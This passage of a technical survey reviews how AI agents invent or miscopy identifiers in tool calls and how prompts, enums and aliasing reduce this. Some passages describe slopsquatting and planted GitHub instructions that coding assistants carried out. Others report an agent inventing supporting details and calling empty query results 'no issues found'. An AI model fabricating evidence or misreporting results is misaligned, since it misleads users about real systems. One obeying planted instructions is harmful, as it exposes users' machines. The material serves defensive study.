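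Errors are unlikely to be independent, however. A model that has selected the right record will probably copy all of its tokens correctly, while one that has selected the wrong record may get many of them wrong. If the model got all 24 tokens wrong in one copy out of 1,000 and made no other mistakes, its accuracy per token would still be 99.9%, but only 0.1% of its copies would fail. The failure rate is highest, at 2.4%, when every wrong token falls in a different copy. Independent errors produce a rate very close to this limit, so the calculation is nearly a worst case for the assumed accuracy.

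Accuracy per token also varies, because predictable parts such as "#W" are easier to copy than random digits, and similar keys nearby make copying harder. The figures for ten copies are based on the assumption that an error in one copy doesn't affect the next, but an agent may copy from its own faulty note.

### Corrupted fields in a travel agent

Measurements of copying in working systems are rare. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Hoang tested an AI travel agent that was already in use. The agent had to show the user lists of flights from two real search services, saved in advance so that the right values were known. Hoang ran each of 50 queries under four conditions, for a total of 200 trials. In three conditions, the model retyped the flights as a Markdown table, as a block of JSON (a standard format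 for structured data) or under a fixed output schema. In the fourth, the program sent the flights straight to the user's screen without the model retyping them.

In the three conditions where the model retyped the data, it corrupted 11 to 13% of the cells. The errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows, and nothing signalled them. The formats differed only on the longest lists, where some tables lost rows and some replies stopped partway. With the fixed schema, the model completed these lists but took 1.5 times as long. Sending the data directly necessarily kept every value intact and was 3.8 times faster than the Markdown table.

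The 11 to 13% is not a rate of miscopying because, according to the follow-up study, the scoring gives zero to a whole table if it has the wrong number of rows. If six of the 50 tables each lost a row and the other 44 were perfect, the average would be 88%, in line with the reported 87 to 89%, even with no miscopied characters. The test also covers values shown to a user, not keys in tool calls.

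The follow-up, Hoang's *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026), looks at whole conversations. When the user asks for only the afternoon departures, for example, the model has to pick out those flights and retype them. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83% of the answers entirely correct with five rows to work from, and 6% with 100. The table size at which performance collapsed ranged from under ten rows for GPT-4o-mini to at least 198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The deployed version of the agent keeps the flights outside the context and uses an ordinary program to filter them. It was correct in all 93 runs of the same test.

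These failures include selection errors as well as copying errors, since an answer also fails if the model leaves out a flight. They do show that errors are not independent across turns, because when the model retypes a table, its mistakes enter the context and it copies them into its next answer. Hoang works for AwardWise and built the study around its product, and the company's own design performed best, but avoiding retyping would be an advantage regardless of who ran the study.

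### Detecting errors from the model's activations

If a model processes a wrong call differently from a right one, a program might detect the error before the call runs. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues at Amazon tested this in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026). For each call, they recorded the last layer's activations (the numbers the model computes for each token) at the function name and the closing bracket, and the average activations over the arguments. A small neural network then used these to estimate the probability that the call was wrong. The method adds very little delay because it needs no extra run of the model.

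The results were mixed. The last column below gives the accuracy of a detector that never raises an alarm:

| Model | Wrong calls detected | Alarms that were correct | Accuracy | Accuracy with no alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 86% | 86% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 71% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen-7B | 62% | 34% | 74% | 83% |

For GPT-OSS-20B, the detector missed nearly half of the wrong calls. Healy and colleagues also report an 86% detection rate for this model, but that figure averages over right and wrong calls. For Qwen-7B, the detector was less accurate than one that never raises an alarm, although such a detector would be useless in practice. Yin and colleagues found a similarly weak signal when they trained simple classifiers to separate correct responses from invented tool use. The best parts of the network gave roughly 64% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

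Running the same request three times and comparing the calls worked better for GPT-OSS-20B. It found 79% of the wrong calls, with 95% accuracy, but it requires extra runs. This method could suit invented keys, because a model with no number to copy may write a different one each time. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. The method would work less well for keys that follow a pattern, since a model could guess "S1" every time.

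It is unclear whether the activation method would detect invented keys. The test calls were mostly to calculators for things like loans and body mass index, which have no records to look up. A call counted as wrong if it didn't match a reference call, and the detector gives the same alarm for a wrong tool, a missing argument and an invented value. Activations also can't reveal a change in the store that the model hasn't seen, such as a deleted note. Developers who use a model through a company's web service usually can't see its activations. Their harness can still search the context for the key, which is a more direct way to check whether the model had anything to copy.

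## How often agents invent identifiers, and what happens next

How often a model invents a key depends mostly on whether the right key is in its context. In most published tests it isn't, so the results measure how readily models guess but not how often a working agent has to guess.

### The Siemens experiment

The most direct measurement for tool calls comes from Chethan, who works at Siemens and tested an agent on simulated data from five factories and a warehouse. Each site had 30 days of work orders, inspections and fault reports, which the agent could query through 12 tools covering things like cycle times, faults and supplier quality. Chethan wrote one question per tool for each site, 72 in all, in the words an engineer would use. A question about defects at the riveting station, for example, gives the station's name, but the tool needs its identifier, S3.

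The model, Qwen3-32B, answered every question twice at temperature 0, a setting at which it always picks the most likely token. In one run, the tools accepted any text as an identifier. In the other, each identifier parameter was an enum, meaning the tool's definition listed the permitted values and what they stood for.

| Condition | Invented identifiers | Empty results | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
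| Free text | 31 (43%) | 27 (38%) | 14 (19%) |
| Enum | 0 | 0 | 72 (100%) |

With the enum, the number of invented identifiers was certain to be zero, as Chethan acknowledges, because the software rejects any value that isn't on the list. The model also chose the right value every time, which is more informative, although five of the six sites had only six stations to choose from.

In *Template-as-Ontology*, Chethan sorts the 31 invented identifiers by type. Eighteen were descriptive names, such as "CNC-Machining" for station S1. Nine were generic, like "Line-1", and four imitated the site's own codes, like "SUP-TORAY-02" where the database had "SUP-CF-TORAY-01". So in most cases the model seems to have identified the station the question was about and lacked only its code. Each site's configuration held the stations' ordinary names, so a tool that accepted names could probably have resolved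 many of these calls.

The free-text condition is about the weakest baseline possible, because the model had no list of valid identifiers and could only guess or ask. Chethan considers this realistic, but a developer who noticed the problem would probably start by putting the identifiers, or a few examples of them, in the prompt. Chethan tested neither. The experiment also covered only one model, which answered one phrasing of each question once per condition. The same person built the sites, wrote the questions and assessed the answers. Statistical uncertainty alone means the rate could be anywhere from 32% to 55%.

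The count is doubtful because Chethan is inconsistent about the empty results. The free-text row adds up to 72 only if the empty results are separate from the invented identifiers. In the text of *The Semantic Training Gap*, though, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers returned empty results and the other four caused database errors, which leaves 27 calls with no reported outcome ($72 - 31 - 14 = 27$). If the columns are separate and the empty results also came from invented identifiers, the rate rises to 81%. The 27 could also have been valid queries that found nothing, but the same questions all found data when the model used the enum, so 43% is probably a minimum.

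Of the 14 correct results, 11 came from tools that take no identifier, and the other three used identifiers carried over from an earlier site. The model seems not to have found a valid identifier for itself in any of them. This is odd, because two of the sample questions contain the identifier that the tool needs (a work order number and an aircraft program), and the model only had to copy it.

### Project addresses and skill names

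Newer models also guess when they lack a key. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with addresses on GitHub, a site where people publish software. An address consists of an owner and a project name, such as "vectifyai/pageindex", but users tend to remember only the project. Spira and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, a project's name and asked for the command that downloads it. Each model answered 100 times for each of 15 projects.

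For five well-known projects from before 2019, the models got the owner wrong 0.9% of the time. For ten popular projects from 2025, they got it wrong 92.4% of the time, and in 53 of the 60 pairings of model and project, the model never named the right owner. Spira and colleagues picked the 2025 projects for being new, and most probably appeared too late to be in the models' training text. The 92.4% therefore isn't a rate for software projects in general, but it may be a better guide to private keys such as order numbers, which models have rarely if ever seen in training.

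An agent that can search the web can look up an address instead of guessing it. In the coding agent Cursor CLI, 93.4% of the addresses were right when the model searched first, and 99.1% were wrong when it didn't. Small changes in wording affected whether it searched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when told to "clone" one project, but it searched in 80% of runs when asked to print the command for cloning it. Gemini 3 Flash did the opposite, searching in 95% of runs with the first wording and 10% with the second.

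Searching is less reliable for skills, which are downloadable sets of instructions for doing a task. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 15,000 requests for a suitable skill to four plain models and eight agents, and told all but one of these to search the web first. They counted a name as invented if they couldn't find it in any registry or on GitHub. The share of invented names ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5.4-mini to 62% for an agent running a small model, Ministral-3 8B. The share averaged 29.4% for requests that matched an existing skill and 43.1% for real questions from forums, many of which no skill could answer.

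A web search can mislead the agent because the invented names are often ordinary phrases, like "text-editor-tool". The search returns plenty of results for those words even if nobody has published a skill under that name.

These percentages count each distinct name once. If the models repeat real names more often than invented ones, users would see a lower share of bad recommendations. Yuan and colleagues also tried retrieval, which puts relevant records into the prompt before the model answers. It cut the average rate from 40.8% to 3.2%, but largely because the models then named no skill. Even the best system found the right skill only about one time in six.

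### Package names since 2024

Researchers have measured invented package names for longer than any other kind. Packages are ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An old rate of 19.7% still circulates as if it were current, including in Churchill (2026), *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*.

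Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write code and collected 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (about 20%) were not in the registries. Three of the models were from OpenAI: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The 13 open models were three sizes each of CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder; and Magicoder, Mistral 7B, Mixtral, OpenChat, WizardCoder and Python versions of WizardCoder and CodeLlama. All 16 are long out of date. The open models invented 21.7% of package names on average, against 5.2% for the OpenAI models, so the overall rate mostly reflects which models were tested.

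Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The version of November 2026 checks the names against the live registries:

| Model | Invented, of all packages named | Answers with an invented package | Refused or returned no code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
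| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per package and the lowest per answer, because it gave no code in nearly a third of its answers. Earlier versions of the study reported higher rates, from 4.6% to 6.1%, mainly because they counted some correct code as wrong. A Python program can import a module whose name differs from its package's name.

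The best model of 2026 invents package names about as often as the best of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 3.59%. Open models have changed the most, and DeepSeek V3.2 now does about as well as its closed competitors. The comparison is rough because Churilov took the names from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models which packages were needed. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

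A model can know a package name from its training text, which helps explain why these rates are so much lower than the ones for new projects on GitHub. For private keys, a working agent's rate depends on two other quantities. Let $m$ be the share of its calls for which the right key is missing from the context, and $g$ the share of those calls in which the model writes a key anyway, instead of asking or searching. Then

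$$\text{rate of invented keys} \approx m \times g$$

Chethan's free-text condition set $m$ close to 1 for every tool that takes an identifier. If compaction instead removed the key before 2% of an agent's calls, and the model guessed in half of those, the agent would invent a key in 1% of its calls. The 2% and the half are made-up figures, and finding the real ones would take records of agents at work.

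*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with business software, is closer to such conditions. It treats invented identifiers, names, times and URLs as a separate class of error from unchecked assumptions. The two are hard to distinguish, since a model that writes an order number it has never seen has arguably made both errors.

### After the look-up

When an agent invents a key, the best outcome is an error message it can act on. When an agent asks Chethan's system for a station called "BOND-1", the software rejects the call and returns the six valid identifiers, and the agent tries again with S4.

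An error message doesn't help an agent complete a task if nobody has the right key. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a study of the models that play the customer in service benchmarks, describes a run in which the simulated customer invented an order number, #W4839216. The look-up returned "Order not found", and the agent asked the customer to check the number. The customer had no other number to give, and the run scored zero. The agent had done nothing wrong, so a failed run in such a benchmark isn't always the agent's fault.

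An empty result is more dangerous because it can look like an answer. Many tools don't fetch a single record but filter a set of records $R$ by a key $k$:

$$\text{filter}(k) = \{\, r \in R : \text{station}(r) = k \,\}$$

If $R$ contains fault reports, this set is empty when station $k$ has no faults, and also when there is no station $k$.

This is how Chethan's agent ended up praising the worst station on the line, after it searched for "BOND-1" instead of S4. It happened during the system's development, before the experiment. In its reply, the agent cited excessive temperatures during adhesive curing and included a chart of fault types. The query returned nothing, so these details can't have come from it, but they would have made the reply more convincing.

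Chethan reports that in the experiment, too, the agent misread the 27 empty results as "no data available" or "no issues found". The second is worse because it is a false statement about the factory, whereas a user who reads that there is no data may check the query. Chethan doesn't give separate counts for the two.

An agent may also keep trying. Chethan's agent averaged 11 tool calls per question without a limit and four when limited to three rounds of calls. On 24 questions with known answers, the limit didn't change the facts in any answer, though three answers differed in detail, such as by giving weekly figures instead of daily ones. Most of the extra calls therefore seem to have added little, but Chethan doesn't report how many were repeated guesses.

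Repeated guessing wastes time and can also lead an agent to use the wrong key. If the agent stops at the first key that works, it has established only that the key exists.

An agent can also reach someone else's record without guessing. Zhao and colleagues tested agents on two airline customers with the same name, and built a similar trap into *τ-bench*. There, the tool looks up customers by name and zip code and returns only the first match. In one variant, it instead returns an error requiring a street address if two customers match. This prevents the mix-up, but in 59 of the 87 tasks the customer's instructions contain only a name and zip code, so the customer has no address to give and the agent can't safely continue.

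Public registries hold so many packages that a name a model invents often already exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the package names invented by small local models were already on PyPI, as lookalikes or low-quality packages. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a paper had given as examples of invented packages, and all four existed. One was "tabula", which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package for that is "tabula-py", while "tabula" formats plain-text tables and was last released in 2012.

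### Invented names that outsiders register

Anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm, so an outsider can turn an invented package name into a real one, whereas only the shop can create an order with the number #W5918274. In what security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker finds a name that models tend to invent and publishes harmful code under it. When a user or agent follows the model's suggestion, the install command succeeds and the code can run on their computer. The attacker has added the invented key $\hat{k}$ to the set of valid keys $S$, so testing whether $\hat{k} \in S$ no longer detects the error.

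The attack depends on models inventing the same name repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each of them ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Some names also recur across models. In 2024, 81% of the invented names each came from only one of the 16 models, but Churilov found 104 names that all five of the newer models invented. An attacker who registered one of those could reach users of several companies' models. Not all of the 104 are available, since the registries block some names and reserve others for their owners.

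People have registered few invented package names so far. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 had been registered within about six months. At least one of the new packages contained malware and one was an empty placeholder. Churilov didn't inspect the files of most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them.

Churilov's list of the names that all the models share was also public by mistake for those six months. Outsiders registered one of the 104 names on it and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. Groups this small could reveal only a large effect of the leak. The danger is real, though, because the models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had earlier found and removed malware.

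Churchill, citing The Register, describes a near miss from August 2026, in which a coding agent recommended a package with an invented name to an engineer at the software firm Softjourn. An attacker had already registered the name, so checking only that the package existed would not have revealed the problem. The firm requires staff to check such recommendations by hand, and the engineer noticed that the project was only a few days old and had almost no downloads.

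Asking the model to check its own suggestion may not help either. In the 2024 study, three of the four models could tell real packages from invented ones with more than 75% accuracy. But for skill names, Yuan and colleagues found an accuracy of 51%, about chance. The skill registries are much newer than PyPI and npm, so the models had probably seen few real skill names in training.

Spira and colleagues registered a GitHub address that several models commonly invented for a popular project and placed test instructions there. When asked for the real project, six coding assistants fetched the planted one in 7 to 20 of 20 trials, depending on the assistant. They carried out the planted instructions in 20% to 65% of all trials. These rates are likely to be near the upper end, because the project was recent and the assistants had only its name.

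An agent can install the wrong package without inventing anything. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes how researchers scanned the documentation that 6,214 company websites publish for AI agents. On 120 of the sites, the documentation pointed to unregistered packages or web domains. The researchers registered a handful of these names and published harmless packages that reported back when a machine ran them. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen followed. Coding agents, including Claude and Codex, made some of the installations. They had copied the names correctly from the companies' own documentation, so checking each name against the agent's context would not have prevented the installations.

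## Instructions, lists and examples in the prompt

Changing the prompt is the cheapest remedy, because it needs no new software. An agent's rate of invented keys is roughly $m \times g$, where $m$ is how often the right key is missing from the context and $g$ is how often the model then writes a key anyway. Listing the valid keys lowers $m$. The other things a prompt can do are to forbid invention, offer a way out and explain where a key comes from, and these can only lower $g$. For the shop's agent, the lines might be:

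| What the prompt does | Line for the shop's agent | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids invention | "Use only order numbers that appear in this conversation or in a tool result." | A string in the right format is the likeliest continuation |
| Offers a way out | "If you don't have the order number, look in your saved notes. If it isn't there, ask the customer." | The tool demands a value |
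| Supplies the keys | "This customer's orders: #W5918302, toaster, $48; #W7046129, office chair, $210." | Nothing in the context supplies the value |
| Explains the source (in the description of `order_id`) | "Number of an existing order. Copy it from the customer's message, a saved note or an order record." | The description gives the format of a number but not where to find one |

The harness sends its instructions and tool definitions with every request, so these lines survive compaction, while Ana's messages may not. But these lines do little about miscopied keys.

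### Forbidding invention

Few researchers have tested the same agent with and without such an instruction. Yin and colleagues did, using the small model that reasoning training had made so prone to inventing tools. Adding the sentence "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you" reduced the hallucination rate only from 90.2% to 87.5% when the model had no tools, and from 100% to 98.9% when it had an irrelevant one.

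This is probably close to a worst case, since the training had raised the rate sharply and the added sentence didn't tell the model what to do instead. The test also involved tool names, not keys. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses worked better, lowering the rates to 55.8% and 71.4%, but it also lowered the model's score on ordinary tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34, while the added sentence had lowered that score by only 0.01.

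A prohibition can also conflict with the rest of the harness. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of agents with unreliable tools, includes the rule "Never invent missing arguments, IDs, paths, amounts, dates" in its prompt. But the same request forces the model to call one particular function. If a required value is missing, the model can't ask for it, so it has to leave the argument out or break the rule.

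### Offering a way out

Models may rarely ask clarifying questions without being prompted to. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a study of ordinary chat, Qwen3.5-27B asked a question in reply to about 2% of vague requests when its prompt didn't mention asking. Two people read a sample of 100 such requests, and each thought that at least 96 called for a question.

The alternative to inventing a key can be a sentence or a tool. A prompt in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (2024) tells the model to check whether the request contains the arguments it needs and, if not, to call a function that passes a question to the user. The shop could add a tool named `ask_customer(question)`. This might suit a model with a strong habit of calling tools, since asking would also be a tool call.

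### The missing-parameter test

The best-known test of whether a model asks for missing information is part of *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a benchmark of tool calls by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025). Its missing-parameter category has 200 scripted conversations, each made by removing one value from a user message in a complete conversation. In one, the user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 without naming the company, and gives Apple's symbol, AAPL, in the next message. The model is supposed to ask for the missing value and place the order once the user provides it.

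Liu and Han found in *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) that the scorer never checks whether the model asked for the missing value. After each turn, the scorer compares the simulated accounts and files with a reference solution, but it skips the turn where the value is missing. The maintainers added a check of that turn in October 2024 and removed it eight days later, choosing to test only whether the model performs correctly once the value arrives. The simulated user follows a fixed script and can't answer questions. If the model asks another question to confirm the order, it fails the whole conversation because it makes no call on a turn where the reference solution has one.

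A guess may do no harm. When gpt-5.4 was told not to ask questions, it tried to buy shares in "PROM", which isn't a valid symbol in the simulation. The order failed without changing anything, and the model went on to pass the task. Qwen3.6-27B guessed AAPL, the most common symbol in the benchmark's answers, and bought exactly the right shares. But it then failed the task because it had nothing left to buy when the user named the company.

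The official scores are therefore a poor guide to which models ask questions. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the missing-parameter conversations in which each of 26 models asked at least one question. GPT-5 asked in 97.5% of them and had an official score of 41.0%. The tool-calling specialist xLAM-2-70b asked in 8.5% and scored 74.5%, the highest of all. But models that ask often don't always score low. GLM 5.1 asked in 85.5% and scored 62.5%.

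Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Qwen3-8B has an official missing-parameter score of 36.0% in that study and 19.5% in *Synthesize and Reward* (2026). Even two runs of the same model can differ. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) ran open models twice under effectively the same conditions, and between 22 and 147 of 800 results changed.

Other benchmarks that score only the outcome can hide guessing too. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tested computer-use agents on requests that could refer to more than one item. Reviewers read the records of 78 successful runs, and in 69 of them the agent had picked the item while at least two were still plausible.

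### Scoring the decision to ask

Liu and Han found a way to score the decision using the benchmark's own material. Every conversation with a gap has a complete twin, so the same request appears once with the value and once without it. They looked only at whether the model tried to change something on that turn, such as placing an order or writing a file, and did not count look-ups. The score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{act} \mid \text{complete}) + P(\text{hold back} \mid \text{incomplete})\big)$$

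Liu and Han checked each pair by hand and kept 223. In 107 of them a value is missing, and in the other 116 the harness has withheld a tool. A model that always acts or never acts scores 50%.

| Model | Official score on these items | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 50.7% | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% |
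| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1% | 89.7% | 66.8% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 52.0% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 75.8% |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

Even the most cautious model acted on 22% of the incomplete requests. Some of these actions required no guessing. For example, a model without the tool for locking a car's doors could still set the parking brake, which the user had also requested. Counting such actions as correct raises the decision scores by three to five points. When the models did not act, another language model classified 86.5% of their replies as asking for the missing value or reporting the missing tool.

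### One added instruction

Liu and Han then ran the closest thing to a controlled trial of how instructions affect whether a model asks for missing values. They told gemma-4-31B-it to make sure it had every required value before changing anything, and otherwise to ask "instead of guessing or making assumptions". They gave gpt-5.4 the opposite instruction, to act at once and ask no questions.

| Model and instruction | Acts with a value missing | Acts when complete | Official missing-parameter score |
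|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B-it, told to ask first | 21.7% → 12.0% | 97.8% → 95.1% | up 0.5 points |
| gpt-5.4, told not to ask | 11.4% → 22.8% | 83.4% → 97.8% | up 13.5 points |

The instruction to ask first nearly halved the unsupported actions, from 40 to 22 in 184 conversations. The effect of such an instruction may be larger, because gemma's standard prompt already included an instruction to point out missing parameters, so the test compared a firmer instruction with a milder one. Each model ran only once per conversation, but a change this lopsided is very unlikely to be noise.

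The official score barely reflected the improvement, but it rose sharply for the model that guessed more. Much of that rise came from conversations in which gpt-5.4 had originally asked for a value, received it and then stopped making calls some turns later. The instruction not to ask also told the model to keep going. A developer choosing between the two prompts by leaderboard score would pick the one that doubled the guessing.

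Giving the agent an alternative to inventing a key seems to work much better than only forbidding invented keys did for Yin and colleagues. The models and tasks differed too much to prove this, and nobody seems to have tested the two instructions separately on the same agent.

### When no tool fits

The leaderboard's irrelevance categories test a different gap, in which the model has tools but none that fits the request. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, lists 240 of these items in one category and 884 in another. In one item, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5, and the only tool calculates body mass index from a person's weight and height. The correct output is no call. To use the tool anyway, a model would have to enter the triangle's height as a person's height and supply a weight that the request doesn't give.

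*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained a small model on 14,999 recorded tasks and found that it got worse on irrelevance items. In the sampled failures, the model called the tool closest in topic and filled in arguments that the request didn't contain. Every training task included a call, so the model had never seen a case where the right response was to make none. The model's missing-parameter score still rose, from 15.5% to 22.5%.

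That result is about training, but examples in a prompt could introduce a similar bias. If every sample conversation in the shop's prompt ends in a refund, the model has no example of what to do when the order number is missing. At least one sample should show the agent asking the customer for the number.

A high irrelevance score can also mislead. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports almost perfect scores on the leaderboard's hallucination measure for Minerva-7B and Moonlight-16B-A3B, two models that often fail at even simple calls. A model that never calls a tool will pass every irrelevance item. The paired score avoids this by giving such a model 50%.

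### Listing the valid keys

If the prompt contains Ana's two order numbers, the model doesn't have to invent one. The remaining errors are choosing the wrong number, which is still a valid key, and miscopying a number.

No controlled test isolates the effect of a list of valid identifiers. The nearest evidence is Chethan's Siemens experiment, in which an enum both listed the valid identifiers and restricted the model to them. The restriction alone can't explain why the model always chose the right one, because to do that it almost certainly had to see what the identifiers stood for.

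The list needs those explanations. S1 is the computer-controlled machining station in Chethan's aerospace factory, but the station where workers dispense ingredients in the pharmaceutical factory. A bare list from S1 to S6 would rule out "BOND-1" but leave the model to guess which station does the bonding. Similarly, Ana's order numbers are much more useful with "toaster" and "office chair" beside them.

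A list typed into the prompt by hand will go out of date and supply stale keys. Chethan's software avoids this by generating the tool definitions and the simulated factory from the same file. The shop's harness could fetch Ana's orders from the database each time it builds the prompt.

### Tool descriptions and error messages

*Writing effective tools for agents* (Anthropic, September 2025) advises developers to describe a tool as they would to a new colleague, explaining the special formats and terms they take for granted. It also recommends unambiguous parameter names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`. With a parameter called `user`, a model might reasonably supply a name.

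Anthropic gives one example of a better tool description correcting an unrequested argument. Claude kept adding "2025" to its web searches, which made the results worse, until Anthropic improved the search tool's description. Anthropic also credits precise changes to tool descriptions with greatly reducing Claude Sonnet 3.5's errors on a programming benchmark, and says that replacing UUIDs with simpler names reduces hallucinations. It gives no figures for either claim. The numbers in its text are token counts, and its charts compare the accuracy of tools written by people with that of tools improved by Claude, for Slack and for the project-management service Asana. The charts cover whole sets of tools, so they don't isolate the effect of a parameter name or an error message.

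Error messages can guide the model after it has guessed. Anthropic recommends giving specific advice on what to do next instead of a bare error code. In the shop, "Error: order not found" could become "No order has the number #W5918274. Don't try another number. Look in your saved notes, or ask the customer." Without "Don't try another number," the model might keep guessing until it found a real order. Listing the valid keys in the message can be safe when there are six stations, but a list of the shop's orders would give the agent other customers' numbers to choose from.

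An error message can help the agent only if the call fails. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that agents often noticed when they had chosen the wrong tool and switched to another, but tended to trust the result and carry on when an argument had the wrong value. Wrong arguments usually cut success rates by over 12%, and wrong tools by less than 8%. Larger models did little better with wrong values. The tool therefore has to report that a station doesn't exist instead of returning an empty list of faults.

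### Lower odds, but no guarantee

An instruction is only more text in the context. If $I$ is the instruction, the most a developer can hope for is

$$0 < P(\hat{k} \notin S \mid c, I) < P(\hat{k} \notin S \mid c)$$

Nothing in a prompt reduces the probability of an invented key to zero. Suppose the shop's agent makes 100,000 calls that need a key, the key is missing for 2% of them, and the agent guesses as often as gemma did. The instruction to ask first would cut guesses from 434 to 240, but a shop that must never refund a stranger needs something stricter.

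The usual reply is that only instructions can remedy invented keys when no list can include the right one. For example, Ana may be the only person who can say which order she means. A parcel's tracking number may be in a courier's database that the shop can't read, and a new note's name isn't in any store until the agent saves it.

This is mostly right, but the harness can also check a tracking number without a list, by searching the context for it and stopping the call if it isn't there. The check can't supply a missing number, so the model still needs an instruction to ask for it.

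Such a check also has to intervene on the right turn. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested one on six models. When a model called a missing tool or used a value it hadn't received, a program withdrew the call and told the model not to call a tool on that turn. This made gpt-5.4 decline in 89.0% of the conversations with a missing tool, up from 65.5%. But the models completed fewer conversations in 11 of the 12 comparisons. For the five open models, at most 49% of the interventions came on the turn where the tool or value was missing. Of the 302 conversations that failed only with the check, 262 included an intervention on a turn where the model should have made a call.

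### Needless questions and crowded prompts

Telling a model to be careful can also make it hesitate when it has everything it needs. On the paired requests, the instruction to ask first prevented 11.7 actions per 100 incomplete requests, but it also stopped 2.7 per 100 complete ones. Let $q$ be the share of requests that lack a value, and suppose that a wrong action costs $r$ times as much as a needless delay. The instruction is then worth having if

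$$11.7\,q\,r > 2.7\,(1-q)$$

With $q$ at 2%, $r$ has to be more than about 11. Paying a stranger $95 is probably worse than 11 unnecessary questions, but a failed look-up isn't. The shop could therefore attach the instruction to `refund_order` but not to `get_order`.

Newer models also ask about things they have already been told. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests computer-using agents that act for varied simulated users. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and only 24% were about something the user had left out. Some of the questions about stated information may have been reasonable requests for confirmation, since agents asked much more often when the user wanted to review an action first. But users left out the most in the information tasks, and only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked questions in more than 5% of those.

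An agent can thus ask both too much and too little. *iPrefBench* (2026) separates details a phone agent could find in the user's history from those only the user knows. By default, even the best agent asked for only 44.3% of the details it had no other way to learn. Given this distinction, the shop's agent should check its notes before asking Ana for a number she has already given.

Lists of keys take up space in the prompt. If an order number and a short label take 20 tokens, listing the 1,000 orders in *τ-bench* would add 20,000 tokens to every request, and listing a million orders would take 20 times the largest Claude context window. Anthropic warns against similar waste in tools, such as making an agent read a whole address book to find one contact, and recommends a search tool instead. Its coding agent, Claude Code, limits a tool's response to 25,000 tokens by default. Listing only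 Ana's orders takes about 40 tokens and keeps Tom Blake's very similar order number out of the context.

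## Short names in place of long identifiers

Even when the right key is in the prompt, the model has to copy it, and a long key gives it more chances to make a mistake. Hale points out in *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad* that a UUID takes 24 tokens in OpenAI's tokenizer, while a three-digit number takes one. With aliasing, the harness gives each identifier a short name, shows the model only that name, and translates it back before a call reaches the database.

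### The translation table

The harness keeps a table of identifiers and their aliases, and uses it as follows:

1. It collects the identifiers in each tool result.
2. If an identifier is already in the table, the harness reuses its alias. Otherwise it creates a new alias and adds the pair to the table.
3. It replaces the identifiers in the result with their aliases and adds the result to the context.
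4. When the model writes a call, the harness looks up each alias and puts the real identifier in its place.
5. If an alias isn't in the table, the harness returns an error instead of running the call.

Hale describes the method for single requests, and Verma, in *LLMs as Unreliable Narrators*, adapts it to long conversations. In the shop, the harness also has to translate Ana's messages, because she gives her order number herself:

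| Step | What the model reads or writes | What Ana or the store sends or receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ana complains | "The toaster from order-1 arrived cracked" | "The toaster from #W5918302 arrived cracked" |
| The agent looks up the order | `get_order("order-1")` | `get_order("#W5918302")` |
| It saves a note | "order-1, cracked toaster, $48" | "#W5918302, cracked toaster, $48" |
| It reads the note the next day | "order-1, cracked toaster, $48" | "#W5918302, cracked toaster, $48" |
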